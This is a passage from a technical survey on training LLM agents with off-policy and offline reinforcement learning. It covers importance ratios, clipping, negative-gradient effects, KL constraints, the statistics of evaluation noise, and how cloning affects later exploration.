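Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026), in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio*, prove that the exact correction for a token is the product of the probability ratios, new policy to old, of every token up to and including it. If an agent's first command has become a hundred times less likely, while the probabilities of its later commands have not changed, the exact weight on the later commands is 0.01, because the new policy is a hundred times less likely to reach that situation. Token-level weighting gives the later commands a weight of 1 because it uses only each token's own ratio.

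The paper's own method, MinPRO, multiplies each token's ratio by the smallest ratio before it, which gives 0.01 in this example. Lei and colleagues tested it on mathematics with deliberately delayed data. With a delay of only two training steps, GRPO and its variant GSPO produced much lower rewards that fluctuated. Training with MinPRO was more stable and reached the highest peak scores.

Clipping typically drops a good token from the update once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and a bad token once its ratio falls below 0.8. Q-Evolve applies clipping to whole steps. Clipping works well when the data are fresh, but with a fixed dataset most tokens eventually leave the range and learning stalls, as happened to PPO in the Llama experiment.

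Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, tested the ratio's two uses, weighting and clipping, separately. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, with two updates per batch of fresh answers. Removing the weighting barely affected stability, but removing clipping made training unstable. The result held for several variants of GRPO, although one variant stayed stable for 300 steps without clipping.

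However, dropping the ratio changes what the model learns. In the failing-test example, the agent can edit right away (A), rerun the test (B) or reinstall the packages (C). Without ratios, each update changes an action's logit by the action's share of the recordings times its advantage. The changes are −0.03 for A, +0.075 for B and −0.045 for C, so the policy correctly moves toward B. But an action that made up 1% of the recordings and always succeeded would gain only about 0.0045 per update, so the policy would still settle on B even though the rare action is better.

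In agent trajectories, the turn is a natural unit between the token and the whole trajectory. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* (2025) computes one importance-sampling ratio per turn. This reduced exploding gradients but did not remove all instability, and some samples still had extremely large or small ratios midway through training. The method therefore also rescales updates when clipping indicates that the data no longer match the policy.

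For logs of human work, the denominator of the ratio is unknown. A developer can estimate it with a model trained to imitate the recordings, or do without ratios. The second option needs another way to limit how far the policy moves.

### Failures that push without limit

A model turns its logits $z_j$ into probabilities $p_j = e^{z_j}/\sum_i e^{z_i}$. For a rejected token $k$, differentiating the log-probability gives

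$$\frac{\partial \log p_k}{\partial z_k} = 1 - p_k, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p_k}{\partial z_j} = -p_j \quad (j \neq k).$$

Training against token $k$ with step size $\eta$ lowers its logit by $\eta(1-p_k)$ and raises every other logit $j$ by $\eta p_j$. As $p_k$ approaches zero, the decrease in token $k$'s logit approaches its maximum of $\eta$ per step. The loss keeps falling as $\log p_k$ goes to minus infinity, so training has no natural stopping point.

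In online training, a model rarely samples a token that has become unlikely, so training rarely lowers that token's probability further. The average downward push on token $k$ is proportional to $p_k(1-p_k)$, where $p_k$ is its probability, and approaches zero as the token becomes less likely. In offline training, a recorded failure appears in every pass over the data, so training keeps pushing its probability down however unlikely it has become.

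The other logits rise in proportion to their own probabilities, so the most likely alternative gains the most. The table shows this effect in the failing-test example, treating each action as one token. Every update trains against C, the worst action, with $\eta = 1$.

| Updates against C | A | B | C | Push on C's logit | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 55% |
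| 1 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 57% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.006 | 0.99 | 55% |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 53% |

After three updates, the agent has almost stopped choosing the worst action, but it does worse than before. Most of the probability went to A, and the probability of B, the best action, fell to about a third of its original value.

In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) credit this explanation to Ren and Sutherland, who call the effect squeezing. They warn against assuming that the effect of a single update persists when training also includes positive examples. At several points during DPO training, they measured whether the negative part of the loss moved the model towards the answers it would eventually give. On prompts like those in the training data, it did not. On related but different prompts,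 it moved the model away from those answers early in training and towards them later. Changing the strength of the negative part during training improved results on several tasks, including tool use.

Failed answers can also dominate the loss by supplying more tokens. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *BAPO* that tokens from successful answers were a minority in mathematics training and contributed less to the loss than tokens from failures. Models write longer answers to problems they find hard, so each failure contains more tokens. As the data got older, the policy's entropy (how varied its choices are) fell faster, gradients exploded and training sometimes collapsed.

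A related imbalance arises when the probabilities of the behaviour policy are missing. *ASymPO* (2026) shows that failures can then outweigh successes in the loss, even though the advantages within a group of attempts add up to zero. The loss multiplies each advantage by a log-probability under the current model, so if the failures have become much less likely than the successes, their terms are larger and the two no longer cancel.

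#### When the preferred action becomes less likely

DPO limits how strongly it pushes down the probability of failures, because a pair's weight shrinks once the model clearly ranks it correctly. But its loss depends only on how the two probabilities change relative to each other. Suppose training on a pair that ranks B above A moves B from 0.3 to 0.6 and A from 0.6 to 0.3. The loss falls by the same amount if B instead drops from 0.3 to 0.2 and A from 0.6 to 0.1, with the other 0.7 going to actions outside the pair.

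*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred answer's probability, and reports it even when training on one prompt with single-token answers. The cause must be the parameters that the tokens share. If every logit could change independently, DPO would only raise the preferred token's logit and lower the rejected one's, so the preferred token's probability would always rise.

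In a real network, the logit of token $j$ is the product $w_j \cdot h$ of a vector for that token and a vector $h$ for the situation. Training on a pair also moves $h$ in the direction $w_+ - w_-$. If the preferred and rejected tokens have similar vectors, this movement does little to raise the preferred token's logit, and a third token whose vector points in the direction $w_+ - w_-$ can gain more. This agrees with *DPO-Shift* (2025), which identifies similarity between the two answers as an important cause of displacement and also finds displacement on test data. Agent data contain many pairs of similar answers, such as two calls to the same tool that differ in one argument.

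Displacement can be harmless if the probability moves to an equally good action, such as the same command with a different explanation, but it is harmful if the model starts to call a tool that doesn't exist. The DPO loss looks the same in both cases, so a developer should plot the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected actions separately.

#### Four ways to limit the push

The simplest remedy is to add an ordinary cloning loss on the preferred actions. Its upward push on a preferred token is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, so the push gets stronger as the token becomes less likely. Agentic-DPO relies on such a loss.

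Another method, AsymRE, lowers the baseline that separates good outcomes from bad ones. If one of four attempts succeeds, using the average reward as the baseline gives advantages of 0.75 for the success and −0.25 for each failure. Lowering the baseline by 0.1 changes them to 0.85 and −0.15. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) shows that this is the same as adding a cloning loss on all the attempts, including the failures.

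The shift has to be large to remove the danger completely. If every success in the failing-test example scores +1 and every failure scores −1, the average score is 0 for A, 0.6 for B and −0.8 for C, so the loss has no lower limit until the shift reaches 0.8. At that point the trained policy succeeds 64% of the time, only slightly more than the filtered clone's 62.4%. A shift of 1 gives failures no weight, which is the same as filtering.

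Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR) avoids this loss of information by treating successes and failures differently. Each success has its full weight, as in cloning. Each failure has the weight

$$\min\left(\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_\beta(\tau)},\, 1\right),$$

which fades as the new policy becomes less likely to repeat the failure, much as it would online. In the failing-test example, training settles at probabilities of 0.38 for A, 0.61 for B and 0.01 for C, and the success rate is 68%.

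In the Llama experiment, each method trained on up to 16 recorded solutions per problem. Plain REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed, and most of its solutions were malformed by the end. DPO did well, but TOPR did better and sharply reduced malformed solutions. TOPR also clearly outperformed training on only the correct solutions, mainly by helping with problems the model had rarely or never solved.

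TOPR may lose this advantage on long trajectories. Its experiments used answers of at most 512 tokens. If each token in a failed trajectory becomes 1% less likely, the trajectory's weight falls to 0.006 after 512 tokens and 0.00004 after 1,000. Failures then have practically no effect on training, and TOPR turns into filtered cloning. Computing the weight separately for each turn might prevent this, but it would no longer correct exactly for the history.

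BAPO adjusts the clipping range at every update. It starts with a narrow range and gradually raises the upper limit, which includes more tokens from successes, and then the lower limit, which excludes more tokens from failures. It stops when successes contribute a chosen share of the loss. A fixed range limits how much the model can learn from rare good tokens, because a token with a probability of 1% stops counting when it reaches 1.2%. In mathematics experiments with data of different ages, BAPO consistently beat both fixed clipping and a version with a higher fixed upper limit.

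BAPO and AsymRE give successes more weight, but TOPR worked best when successes made up only 10 to 20% of the effective data. The difference is probably due to TOPR's taper, which reduces the weight of failures the model has already unlearned. This lets TOPR safely include many failures. Without a taper, the same mixture could damage the model.

### A policy that leaves the data

A loss on recorded trajectories can leave the probabilities of all other trajectories undetermined. Training may then move probability to actions that nobody tried, and the loss would not show it. Divergence from the reference policy is more informative than the loss. When Zhang and colleagues ran GRPO with one update per batch, so that clipping never activated, the reward rose and later collapsed while the divergence climbed.

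In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) prove that, for a broad class of updates, training on old data can leave the best policy unchanged in only two ways. One is to use the full trajectory ratio, which has very high variance. The other is to combine a KL penalty with a baseline equal to the value under that penalty. The average over several attempts can supply this baseline.

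The KL approach works because the penalty exactly offsets differences in reward at the best policy. Actions with higher rewards have become more likely and incur a larger penalty, so every trajectory has the same reward minus penalty, and updates stop changing the policy. Like TBRM, which Cao and colleagues show leads to the same policies, this approach requires a deterministic environment, because otherwise chance outcomes would also change the policy.

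It also needs data that cover every policy the model could adopt, including bad ones. With a lower baseline, the data need to cover only the policy one hopes to match. Lowering the baseline adds a cloning term, which in effect makes the learner pessimistic about everything else.

Cao and colleagues tested this in a tree of six binary decisions with 63 situations, using a table of probabilities instead of a language model. The demonstrator chose the better action 97% of the time, and the data contained 128 groups of eight attempts. Regret is the shortfall from the best possible score of about 4.4.

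| Method | Baseline shift | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, plain average as baseline | 0 | 1.366 |
| The same with a lowered baseline | 0.0039 | 0.0027 |
| | 0.0387 | 0.0002 |
| | 0.309 | 0.0041 |
| | 3.87 | 0.0425 |
| Cloning | – | 0.0574 |

Without a shift, the method that used rewards did 24 times worse than copying. Even a very small shift removed nearly all of the problem. The shift was still needed with more data. With a million groups from an even more reliable demonstrator, the regret without a shift was still about 1.5. In a separate test, a less reliable demonstrator helped. The regret without a shift fell from 1.33 to 0.01 as the share of bad actions in the data rose from 1% to 30%, because the learner finally had data on what those actions lead to.

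#### Choosing the strength of the constraint

The theory by Cao and colleagues gives a starting value for the shift. With $n$ groups of $m$ attempts it is

$$\delta = \frac{m-1}{2m\sqrt{n}},$$

which is 0.039 in the table. Values eight times too large or ten times too small still beat cloning by a wide margin.

For the KL penalty, suppose a task has a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the agent's actions fully determine the outcome. The best policy under a penalty of strength $\beta$ then multiplies the reference policy's odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$. To allow an improvement from a success rate of $p$ to one of $q$, the strength should be

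$$\beta = \frac{1}{\log\frac{q}{1-q} - \log\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

For example, raising the success rate from 20% to 50% requires a $\beta$ of 0.72. The next table shows the success rates that other values of $\beta$ allow when the reference policy succeeds 20% of the time.

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Highest success rate the penalty favours | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 0.47 |
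| 0.25 | 93% | 1.27 |

These are limits, not predictions, because the data may not show how to reach such a success rate. The actual divergence also depends on the learning rate and the length of training. A developer can measure it without an environment by sampling the next action at histories from held-out recordings and comparing the probabilities the two policies assign to that action. A sensible procedure is to train with several values of $\beta$ and discard any run in which successful held-out recordings become less likely than they were at the start.

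The choice of reference model matters as much as the strength of the penalty for diverging from it. If the reference is a model cloned from the recordings, the penalty keeps the agent near the data. Using the original model, before any cloning, protects its existing abilities but may pull the agent away from the demonstrations.

A conservative value penalty, such as the extra term in ILQL, instead makes the critic assign lower values to actions with little support in the data, and leaves the policy free to choose among the others. In the failing-test example, a tight KL limit prevents the policy from always choosing B, even with thirty recordings of it, but a conservative critic would allow it. However, this approach needs a critic. The 2026 methods for large models mostly avoid using one, so their results do not show which kind of pessimism works better.

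Early stopping limits every change equally, whether or not the data support it. In the earlier table, stopping after one update against C would have kept the gain from 55% to 57%, but the training loss does not show that the second update is a mistake. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* also argues that early stopping, KL penalties and lowered baselines all achieve stability by partly ignoring the failures. Early stopping is a useful safeguard on top of another constraint if the stopping rule uses held-out data.

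### Losing format, diversity and general ability

The output format often breaks first, because a single wrong token can make a whole command unusable. When plain REINFORCE collapsed in the Llama experiment, the outputs were missing their answer lines. The share of malformed outputs is easy to measure at every checkpoint, since it requires only the parser and no environment. Initial cloning prevents much of the problem, and without it the models in Agentic-DPO never produced an action that the parser accepted.

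Training with rewards can also correct a model's formatting errors. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* trained Llama 3 8B to check solutions to mathematics problems, and the share of its verdicts that a program could not read fell from 34.2% to 0.9%. Its accuracy rose from 32.6% to 70.9%, but much of that gain may have come from writing readable verdicts.

When a model loses diversity, its entropy falls, or its success rate rises for single attempts but not when it gets many attempts. Xi and colleagues explain how clipping contributes to this loss. Raising the probability of likely tokens and lowering that of unlikely ones both sharpen the distribution. Raising the probability of unlikely good tokens would flatten it, but a fixed clipping range blocks many of those updates. Entropy and performance both rose when the researchers raised the upper limit, and both fell when they relaxed the lower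 limit, which let in more unlikely tokens from failures.

General ability is the least studied of these losses. The main results for TOPR, BAPO and the newer methods below are in mathematics or programming, the same areas used for training. Those scores don't measure whether a model has become worse at following instructions or writing in another language. A developer who needs these abilities has to test them separately, and can mix some general training data into the cloning loss if they decline.

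### How old the data may be

Even slightly outdated data hurts the standard algorithms. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) varied the number of updates per batch of answers from 4 to 16 and found that GRPO, GSPO and DAPO all became less accurate as the number rose. Other objectives work with much older data.

Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, introduced OAPL, which trains on answers from a frozen copy of the model and replaces the copy only occasionally. For a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt $x$, it estimates the value of the prompt and then minimises a squared error:

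$$\hat V(x) = \beta_1 \log \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} e^{r_i/\beta_1}, \qquad \left(\beta_2 \log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i \mid x)} - \big(r_i - \hat V(x)\big)\right)^2.$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $y_i$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the frozen copy. The loss uses the logarithm of the probability ratio rather than weighting by the ratio itself, so a 1,000-token trajectory whose tokens have each become 1% more likely contributes a log-ratio of about 10 instead of a weight of 21,000. Once a failed answer becomes unlikely enough, training raises its probability again, so the loss has a lower limit.

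In theory $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are the same number, but Ritter and colleagues set them to 1 and 0.001. If half of the answers in a group are correct, the estimated value is 0.62 and a correct answer has an advantage of 0.38. The target log-ratio for that answer is $0.38 / 0.001 = 380$, which training is unlikely to reach. The penalty is still noticeable for long answers. If the log-ratio changes by 0.02 per token, the penalty over 10,000 tokens is $0.001 \times 0.02 \times 10{,}000 = 0.2$. The same $\beta_2$ would hardly restrain an agent that writes 500 tokens, so the setting does not transfer directly.

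Ritter and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on competition mathematics, replacing the copy every 50 updates. OAPL beat GRPO with importance ratios on all three benchmarks, although GRPO's data were at most one step old. OAPL also avoided the entropy collapse that occurred with GRPO, and it improved on the untrained model even with 256 tries per problem. Training remained stable when they replaced the copy every 100 updates.

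The longest delay was in programming. The team sampled eight answers per problem from a 14-billion-parameter model, removed the problems it never solved, and trained on this fixed set for about 400 updates. They then sampled answers to 4,000 problems from the improved model and trained on those for four passes. The final model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, which was trained from the same base model with a variant of GRPO, while using about 200,000 answers to DeepCoder's 650,000. The team picked the best of four checkpoints using the test benchmark, which somewhat inflates OAPL's score.

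A delay of 400 updates sounds extreme, but the data still came from the same model before training. Recordings of people or of another model can be further away than any such delay. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*, come closer to that case with a method called CBPO. It uses the same kind of squared error, but with a permanently fixed reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and a single $\beta$:

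$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r}{\beta} + \log \hat Z(x)\right)^2.$$

The number $\hat Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over 24 answers from the reference policy. As in ShiQ, the target for each answer does not depend on its source, so one dataset can include demonstrations, failures and the model's old attempts. The source still affects training indirectly, because it determines which answers the dataset contains.

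Cheng and colleagues trained on about 16,000 mathematics problems, each with two correct solutions and one wrong one from a 32-billion-parameter model. The scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Training of Qwen3-1.7B | Single attempt (%) | At least one success in 32 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, offline | 36.8 | 54.1 |
| DPO, offline | 37.0 | 53.9 |
| CBPO, offline | 38.3 | 55.8 |
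| CBPO, only the model's current answers | 41.8 | 63.0 |
| CBPO, the model's current and earlier answers | 42.7 | 64.6 |
| CBPO, demonstrations and the model's answers | 44.6 | 68.5 |

With fixed data, using rewards raised scores by 1.5 points over cloning for this model and by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B. Some of this gain may come from the data rather than the loss, because the offline version of CBPO also trains on the reference policy's own answers. New answers from the model being trained helped far more. Keeping old answers also helped, since removing them from the full method lowered scores by 1.9 points with a single attempt and 3.7 points with 32 attempts.

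OAPL and CBPO have thus been shown to tolerate old data only in mathematics and programming, where the model writes a single answer and nothing unpredictable happens along the way. Both methods use a squared error that compares a trajectory's actual reward with its probability, so they share the problem that Cao and colleagues identify in random environments. In a log of customer conversations, the customer's mood can decide the outcome, so the same loss would partly train the agent to imitate whatever it said to the easiest customers.

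## Testing the trained agent and deciding whether to collect new trajectories

Developers have to run a trained agent to measure how often it finishes its tasks. The training loss, the divergence from the reference policy and the critic's scores can reveal a damaged model, but they don't measure its success rate. Test results also help developers decide whether the fixed dataset was enough or whether the agent should record new trajectories.

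### What a fair comparison includes

Showing that an agent outperforms its demonstrators requires scoring both on the same tasks, but many experiments never test the demonstrators. In the step-masking experiment by Slinko and colleagues, 39% of the teacher's recorded attempts succeeded, and the best student solved 32.2% of SWE-bench Verified. These rates can't be used to rank the two, because the recorded attempts were on different tasks, with synthetic bugs, and the teacher has no score on SWE-bench Verified.

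A fair comparison between the student and its demonstrators also requires the same scaffold, the program that gives a model tools and carries out its commands. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports that the coding model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with one scaffold and 34.9% with another. A student with a better scaffold than its demonstrators could seem to surpass them by almost 30 percentage points without having learned anything. Different limits on time, steps and retries can have the same effect.

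An agent that outperforms its demonstrators may not have needed reinforcement learning, because filtered behavior cloning can also outperform them, as it did in the Digi-Q experiments.

Both methods should start from the same base model and the same raw recordings. Filtering leaves the clone with fewer trajectories, so it may need more passes over them to get an equal amount of training. A developer should try as many settings for the clone as for the other method, and choose among them using tasks outside the final test.

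### How many trials a small gain needs

An agent that attempts every task in a benchmark twice will usually get two different scores. Suppose the scores of such runs have a standard deviation of $s$ points. To detect a true difference of $\delta$ points between two agents 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each agent needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, s^2}{\delta^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{s^2}{\delta^2}$$

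runs. Bjarnason and colleagues measured $s$ with 60,000 trajectories from three models, running each configuration ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The standard deviation was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, and the best and worst of ten identical runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. With $s = 1.5$, the formula gives 9 runs for a gain of two points and 36 for a gain of one. Their own power analysis, as *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) quotes it, arrives at the same numbers.

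Slinko and colleagues found similar noise, with differences of up to 4.8 points between two evaluation runs of the same trained model. Models trained with different seeds still differed by 1.1 points on average after the scores from seven runs of each model were averaged, so extra evaluation runs can't remove this source of error. This difference corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.0 point between training runs. Testing whether a method is better, and not just one trained model, therefore requires repeating the training.

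| True gain (points) | Test runs per agent, to compare two finished agents | Training runs per method, to compare two methods |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 9 | 4 |
| 1 | 36 | 16 |

The middle column assumes $s = 1.5$, and the last column assumes seven test runs of each trained model. The smallest numbers are optimistic, because one or two runs can't show how large the noise is in a new setting. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends measuring this noise locally before treating a small difference as an improvement.

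By this calculation, confirming step masking's 1.3-point lead over filtered cloning would take about ten training runs per method. That comparison used only one trained model per method, so its confidence interval accounts for random variation between test runs but not between training runs.

Smaller benchmarks are noisier. If the tasks' success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the success rate from a single run on 100 tasks has a standard deviation of 4.1 points, and detecting even a five-point gain requires 11 runs per agent.

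These numbers apply to a fixed list of tasks. A claim about similar tasks in general also has to allow for luck in which tasks the benchmark contains. For two agents that attempt the same $n$ tasks $K$ times each, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the smallest detectable difference as

$$\delta = 2.8\,\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K + \sigma_B^2/K}{n}}.$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the average variances of a single attempt by each agent, and $\omega^2$ measures how much the true difference between the agents varies from task to task. With the paper's illustrative values of 1/6 for the first two and 1/9 for $\omega^2$, a 500-task benchmark can detect a difference of 8.4 points with one attempt per task and 4.8 points with ten, but more attempts cannot lower this below 4.2 points. Two agents trained from the same base model on the same recordings will usually find the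 same tasks hard, which makes $\omega^2$ smaller. If it is 0.02, the limit falls to 1.8 points. This gain is available only when the agents are compared task by task, rather than by their separately published averages.

Setting the sampling temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most probable token, does not eliminate variation between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues still found standard deviations above 1.5 points, because the software that runs the models is not perfectly repeatable. Setting the temperature to zero can also change what the test measures. With one of the scaffolds, it lowered the success rate of DeepSWE-preview, a coding agent trained with reinforcement learning, from 31.4% to 20.4%.

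An average success rate also doesn't show how consistent an agent is. With its own training scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4% of the tasks per attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. The share solved every time may matter most for an agent that serves customers.

### Why recordings are a poor test when actions are texts

A developer who can't run the agent might rank candidates on held-out recordings by how often each one reproduces the recorded action. This is easy to count, but it measures imitation, so an agent that improves on its demonstrators gets a worse score.

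Reweighting the recorded outcomes by importance ratios can fail even for a single long message, because a few recordings dominate the average. The candidate agent would nearly always write a different message, and the recordings don't contain the results of that message.

A critic can score those new messages, but if the same critic guided the training, its scores will be too high, because training has already moved the candidate towards messages that the critic overrates. A second critic, trained on separate recordings, removes part of this bias. Neither critic's scores show how a customer would react to an offer that no employee ever made.

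### PolicyLift: judging strategies instead of wordings

*Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) makes the problem smaller by sorting texts into a few strategies. Its method, PolicyLift, needs records of a situation $X$, a text $A$ and an outcome $Y$.

In the first stage, a network $g$ learns to assign each text one of $K$ codes. It minimises

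$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i - f(X_i, g(A_i))\big)^2 + \beta\sum_{c=1}^{K} D(P_X, Q_c) + \gamma\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_C \,\|\, \text{uniform}),$$

where $f$ predicts the outcome from the situation and the code. The first term favours codes that help to predict the outcome. In the second, $P_X$ is the distribution of all recorded situations, $Q_c$ the distribution of those in which code $c$ occurred, and $D$ a distance between the two. If employees only ever offered refunds to calm customers, the effect of a refund on an angry one would be a guess, and this term discourages such codes. The last term keeps the shares of the codes, $p_C$, from becoming too unequal.

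The second stage estimates the average outcome of each code in each situation and picks the best one, ignoring codes that the original system uses there with probability below a threshold $\tau$. In the third stage, the original system writes messages until one has the chosen code, which takes at most $1/\tau$ attempts on average.

In the failing-test example, suppose no two of the 100 recorded messages are worded the same. Thirty are some version of rerunning the test (B), and 24 of those led to success. PolicyLift would choose B and have the original system write messages until it produced a B message, which takes 3.3 attempts on average. The agent then succeeds 80% of the time, because its B messages come from the same source as the recorded ones. If another model wrote them, it might rerun the wrong test, and the recorded 80% would no longer apply. Schweisthal and colleagues call this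 difference the deployment gap and prove that sampling from the original system removes it.

PolicyLift raised the average reward from 0.103 to 0.236 on a public benchmark of personalised movie texts, in which a simulator trained on people's responses supplies the reward. A method that was also given the prompt that produced each text reached 0.227.

The evidence for the learned codes was weaker on news headlines. They improved the reward by 0.048, compared with 0.040 for random codes, a difference within the margin of error. Leaving out the two balancing terms reduced the gain to 0.006, so the choice of codes can matter a great deal even when learned codes have no clear advantage over random ones.

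PolicyLift handles single decisions. Over ten steps, three codes give 59,049 possible sequences, so data is again too scarce. PolicyLift also needs continued access to whatever wrote the original texts. A clone could stand in for human employees here, but the guarantee would then depend on how well it imitates them. The estimates assume that the recorded situation includes everything that influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. If employees gave refunds to people who sounded honest on the phone, a written log would make refunds look better than they are.

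The codes could also give a rough ranking of other candidates, by coding the messages each would write and looking up how those strategies turned out in the recordings. That ranking ignores differences in quality between messages with the same code, which may be all that separates two good agents. Recordings are therefore more useful for rejecting candidates that break the format or choose poor strategies than for picking the best of the rest.

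### When to let the agent make its own recordings

The main argument for collecting new trajectories is that an agent's mistakes lead it into situations its demonstrators never encountered. A few of the agent's own attempts will show these situations, which more recordings from the same experts would miss.

However, letting the agent act to collect new trajectories can be slow and dangerous. In *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025) point out that a policy learning from scratch can damage equipment or users' trust long before it becomes competent. They also consider it impractical to keep an expert constantly available for corrections, as DAgger requires. Even safe trials take time, which is why online training was so much slower than cloning in the Agentic-DPO experiments.

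A simulator removes much of the cost if someone can build one. Chen, Faria and colleagues' *DR Tulu 2* trains research agents on a stored collection of web pages instead of the live web. This reduced the cost of searches from $4,548 to $17.52 and the waiting time per attempt from 186 seconds to 0.8 seconds. When tested on the live web, these agents did as well as agents trained on it. An upset customer is much harder to simulate than a search engine, whose results are documents that one can store.

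Training entirely offline is the natural choice when every attempt affects a real person or can't be undone, but it can do little to prepare the agent for situations missing from the recordings.

Repeated rounds of collecting and retraining are a compromise between offline and online training. The developer releases a fixed version of the agent, records its attempts, labels them, trains a new version offline and tests it before release. Customers never use a half-trained policy, and people can review every version. Even filtered cloning can keep improving an agent this way, as long as each round uses new recordings. The rounds should also include new tasks, since Song and colleagues' agents eventually got worse when trained repeatedly on the same tasks.

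Online reinforcement learning that starts from a clone corrects mistakes fastest, but it needs an environment that can run thousands of attempts and check them automatically. Demonstrations make those attempts more productive. Macuglia and colleagues first clone an expert, then allow exploration only among policies close to the clone. The distance they allow shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations. They prove that, over a fixed number of trials, the reward lost while learning approaches zero as $n$ grows. The proof shows how demonstrations make exploration safer and more efficient, but it assumes that the expert is optimal, so it doesn't show how an agent could surpass mediocre demonstrators.

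### How cloning can limit later learning

An agent can't learn from online practice that an action is good if it never tries that action. Suppose B is the best action in some situation, and demonstrators choose it with probability 0.3. If the recordings contain that situation only three times, there is a 34% chance that none of them shows B. In that case, a perfect clone of the recordings never chooses B, and no amount of online practice will reveal that B is best.

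Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, address this by training the policy on what the demonstrator might plausibly have done, given how little the data show. With a finite list of $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions, their broader policy is

$$\hat\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{n(s,a) + 1}{n(s) + |\mathcal{A}|},$$

where $n(s)$ counts the recordings of a situation and $n(s,a)$ those in which the demonstrator chose action $a$. This adds one imaginary recording of every action. If all three real recordings show A, the probabilities of A, B and C become 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6. With the full hundred recordings they are 0.59, 0.30 and 0.11, almost the same as the clone's. The policy is therefore more varied only where the demonstrator's behaviour is uncertain.

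Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that mixing a small share of this policy into the clone preserves the clone's performance guarantee up to a constant factor and gives each of the demonstrator's actions a reasonable chance of being tried. Adding the same amount of randomness everywhere is less efficient because it also causes mistakes in situations where the right action is clear.

They tested the idea on robots, whose movements are continuous and can't be counted. They trained many predictors on resampled versions of the demonstrations and added noise to the recorded actions wherever the predictions differed. A policy trained on these altered actions then attempted a task up to 2,000 times. They trained a critic on these attempts and used it to choose the best of several proposed actions at each step. The table shows average success rates on 16 simulated kitchen tasks.

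| First stage | Before the attempts (%) | After 2,000 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 22.2 | 36.3 |
| Cloning with equal noise everywhere | 20.9 | 47.6 |
| Posterior behavioural cloning | 23.5 | 63.4 |

The two policies were about equally good at first, but the broader policy improved three times as much as the clone. On a real robot arm that had to put corn in a pot, 100 attempts raised the clone's success from 3 to 5 out of 20 and the broader policy's from 7 to 13.

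Most of the broader policy's benefit came from providing better actions to choose from during the test, not from collecting more informative attempts. In a simulated lifting task, the success rate was 81.3% when the broader policy both collected the attempts and proposed the test actions, and 82.7% when the ordinary clone collected the attempts instead. When the broader policy collected the attempts and the clone proposed the actions, success fell to 29.4%.

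Wagenmaker and colleagues leave open whether this would help language models. The counting formula would not work on tokens, because 128,000 imaginary recordings would outweigh three real ones and the agent would write nonsense. A language model also never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, but it can make a useful command so unlikely that the agent almost never writes it. The language-model studies they cite suggest that the underlying problem affects language models too. A low cloning loss in those studies did not predict good results after further training, and sometimes went with worse ones because the model had become overconfident.

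A developer who plans online training should compare cloned models by the share of tasks each solves at least once in several attempts, as well as by loss and single-attempt success. That share is a better guide to what online training could reinforce.

### What large developers do

Companies that build the strongest models rely heavily on online training. In the December lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning on complete reasoning traces as preparation for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning stage uses around a million environments, and large runs occupy more than 10,000 GPUs for weeks.

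The computation used for reinforcement learning has grown quickly relative to pretraining. For DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, reinforcement learning took about 5% as many processor-hours as pretraining. For Beam, a model from October 2026, it took more than 1.7 times as many as pretraining and involved over 100 million attempts. The OpenThinkerAgent clone described earlier learned from 100,000 recordings, about a thousandth of the number of attempts used for Beam.

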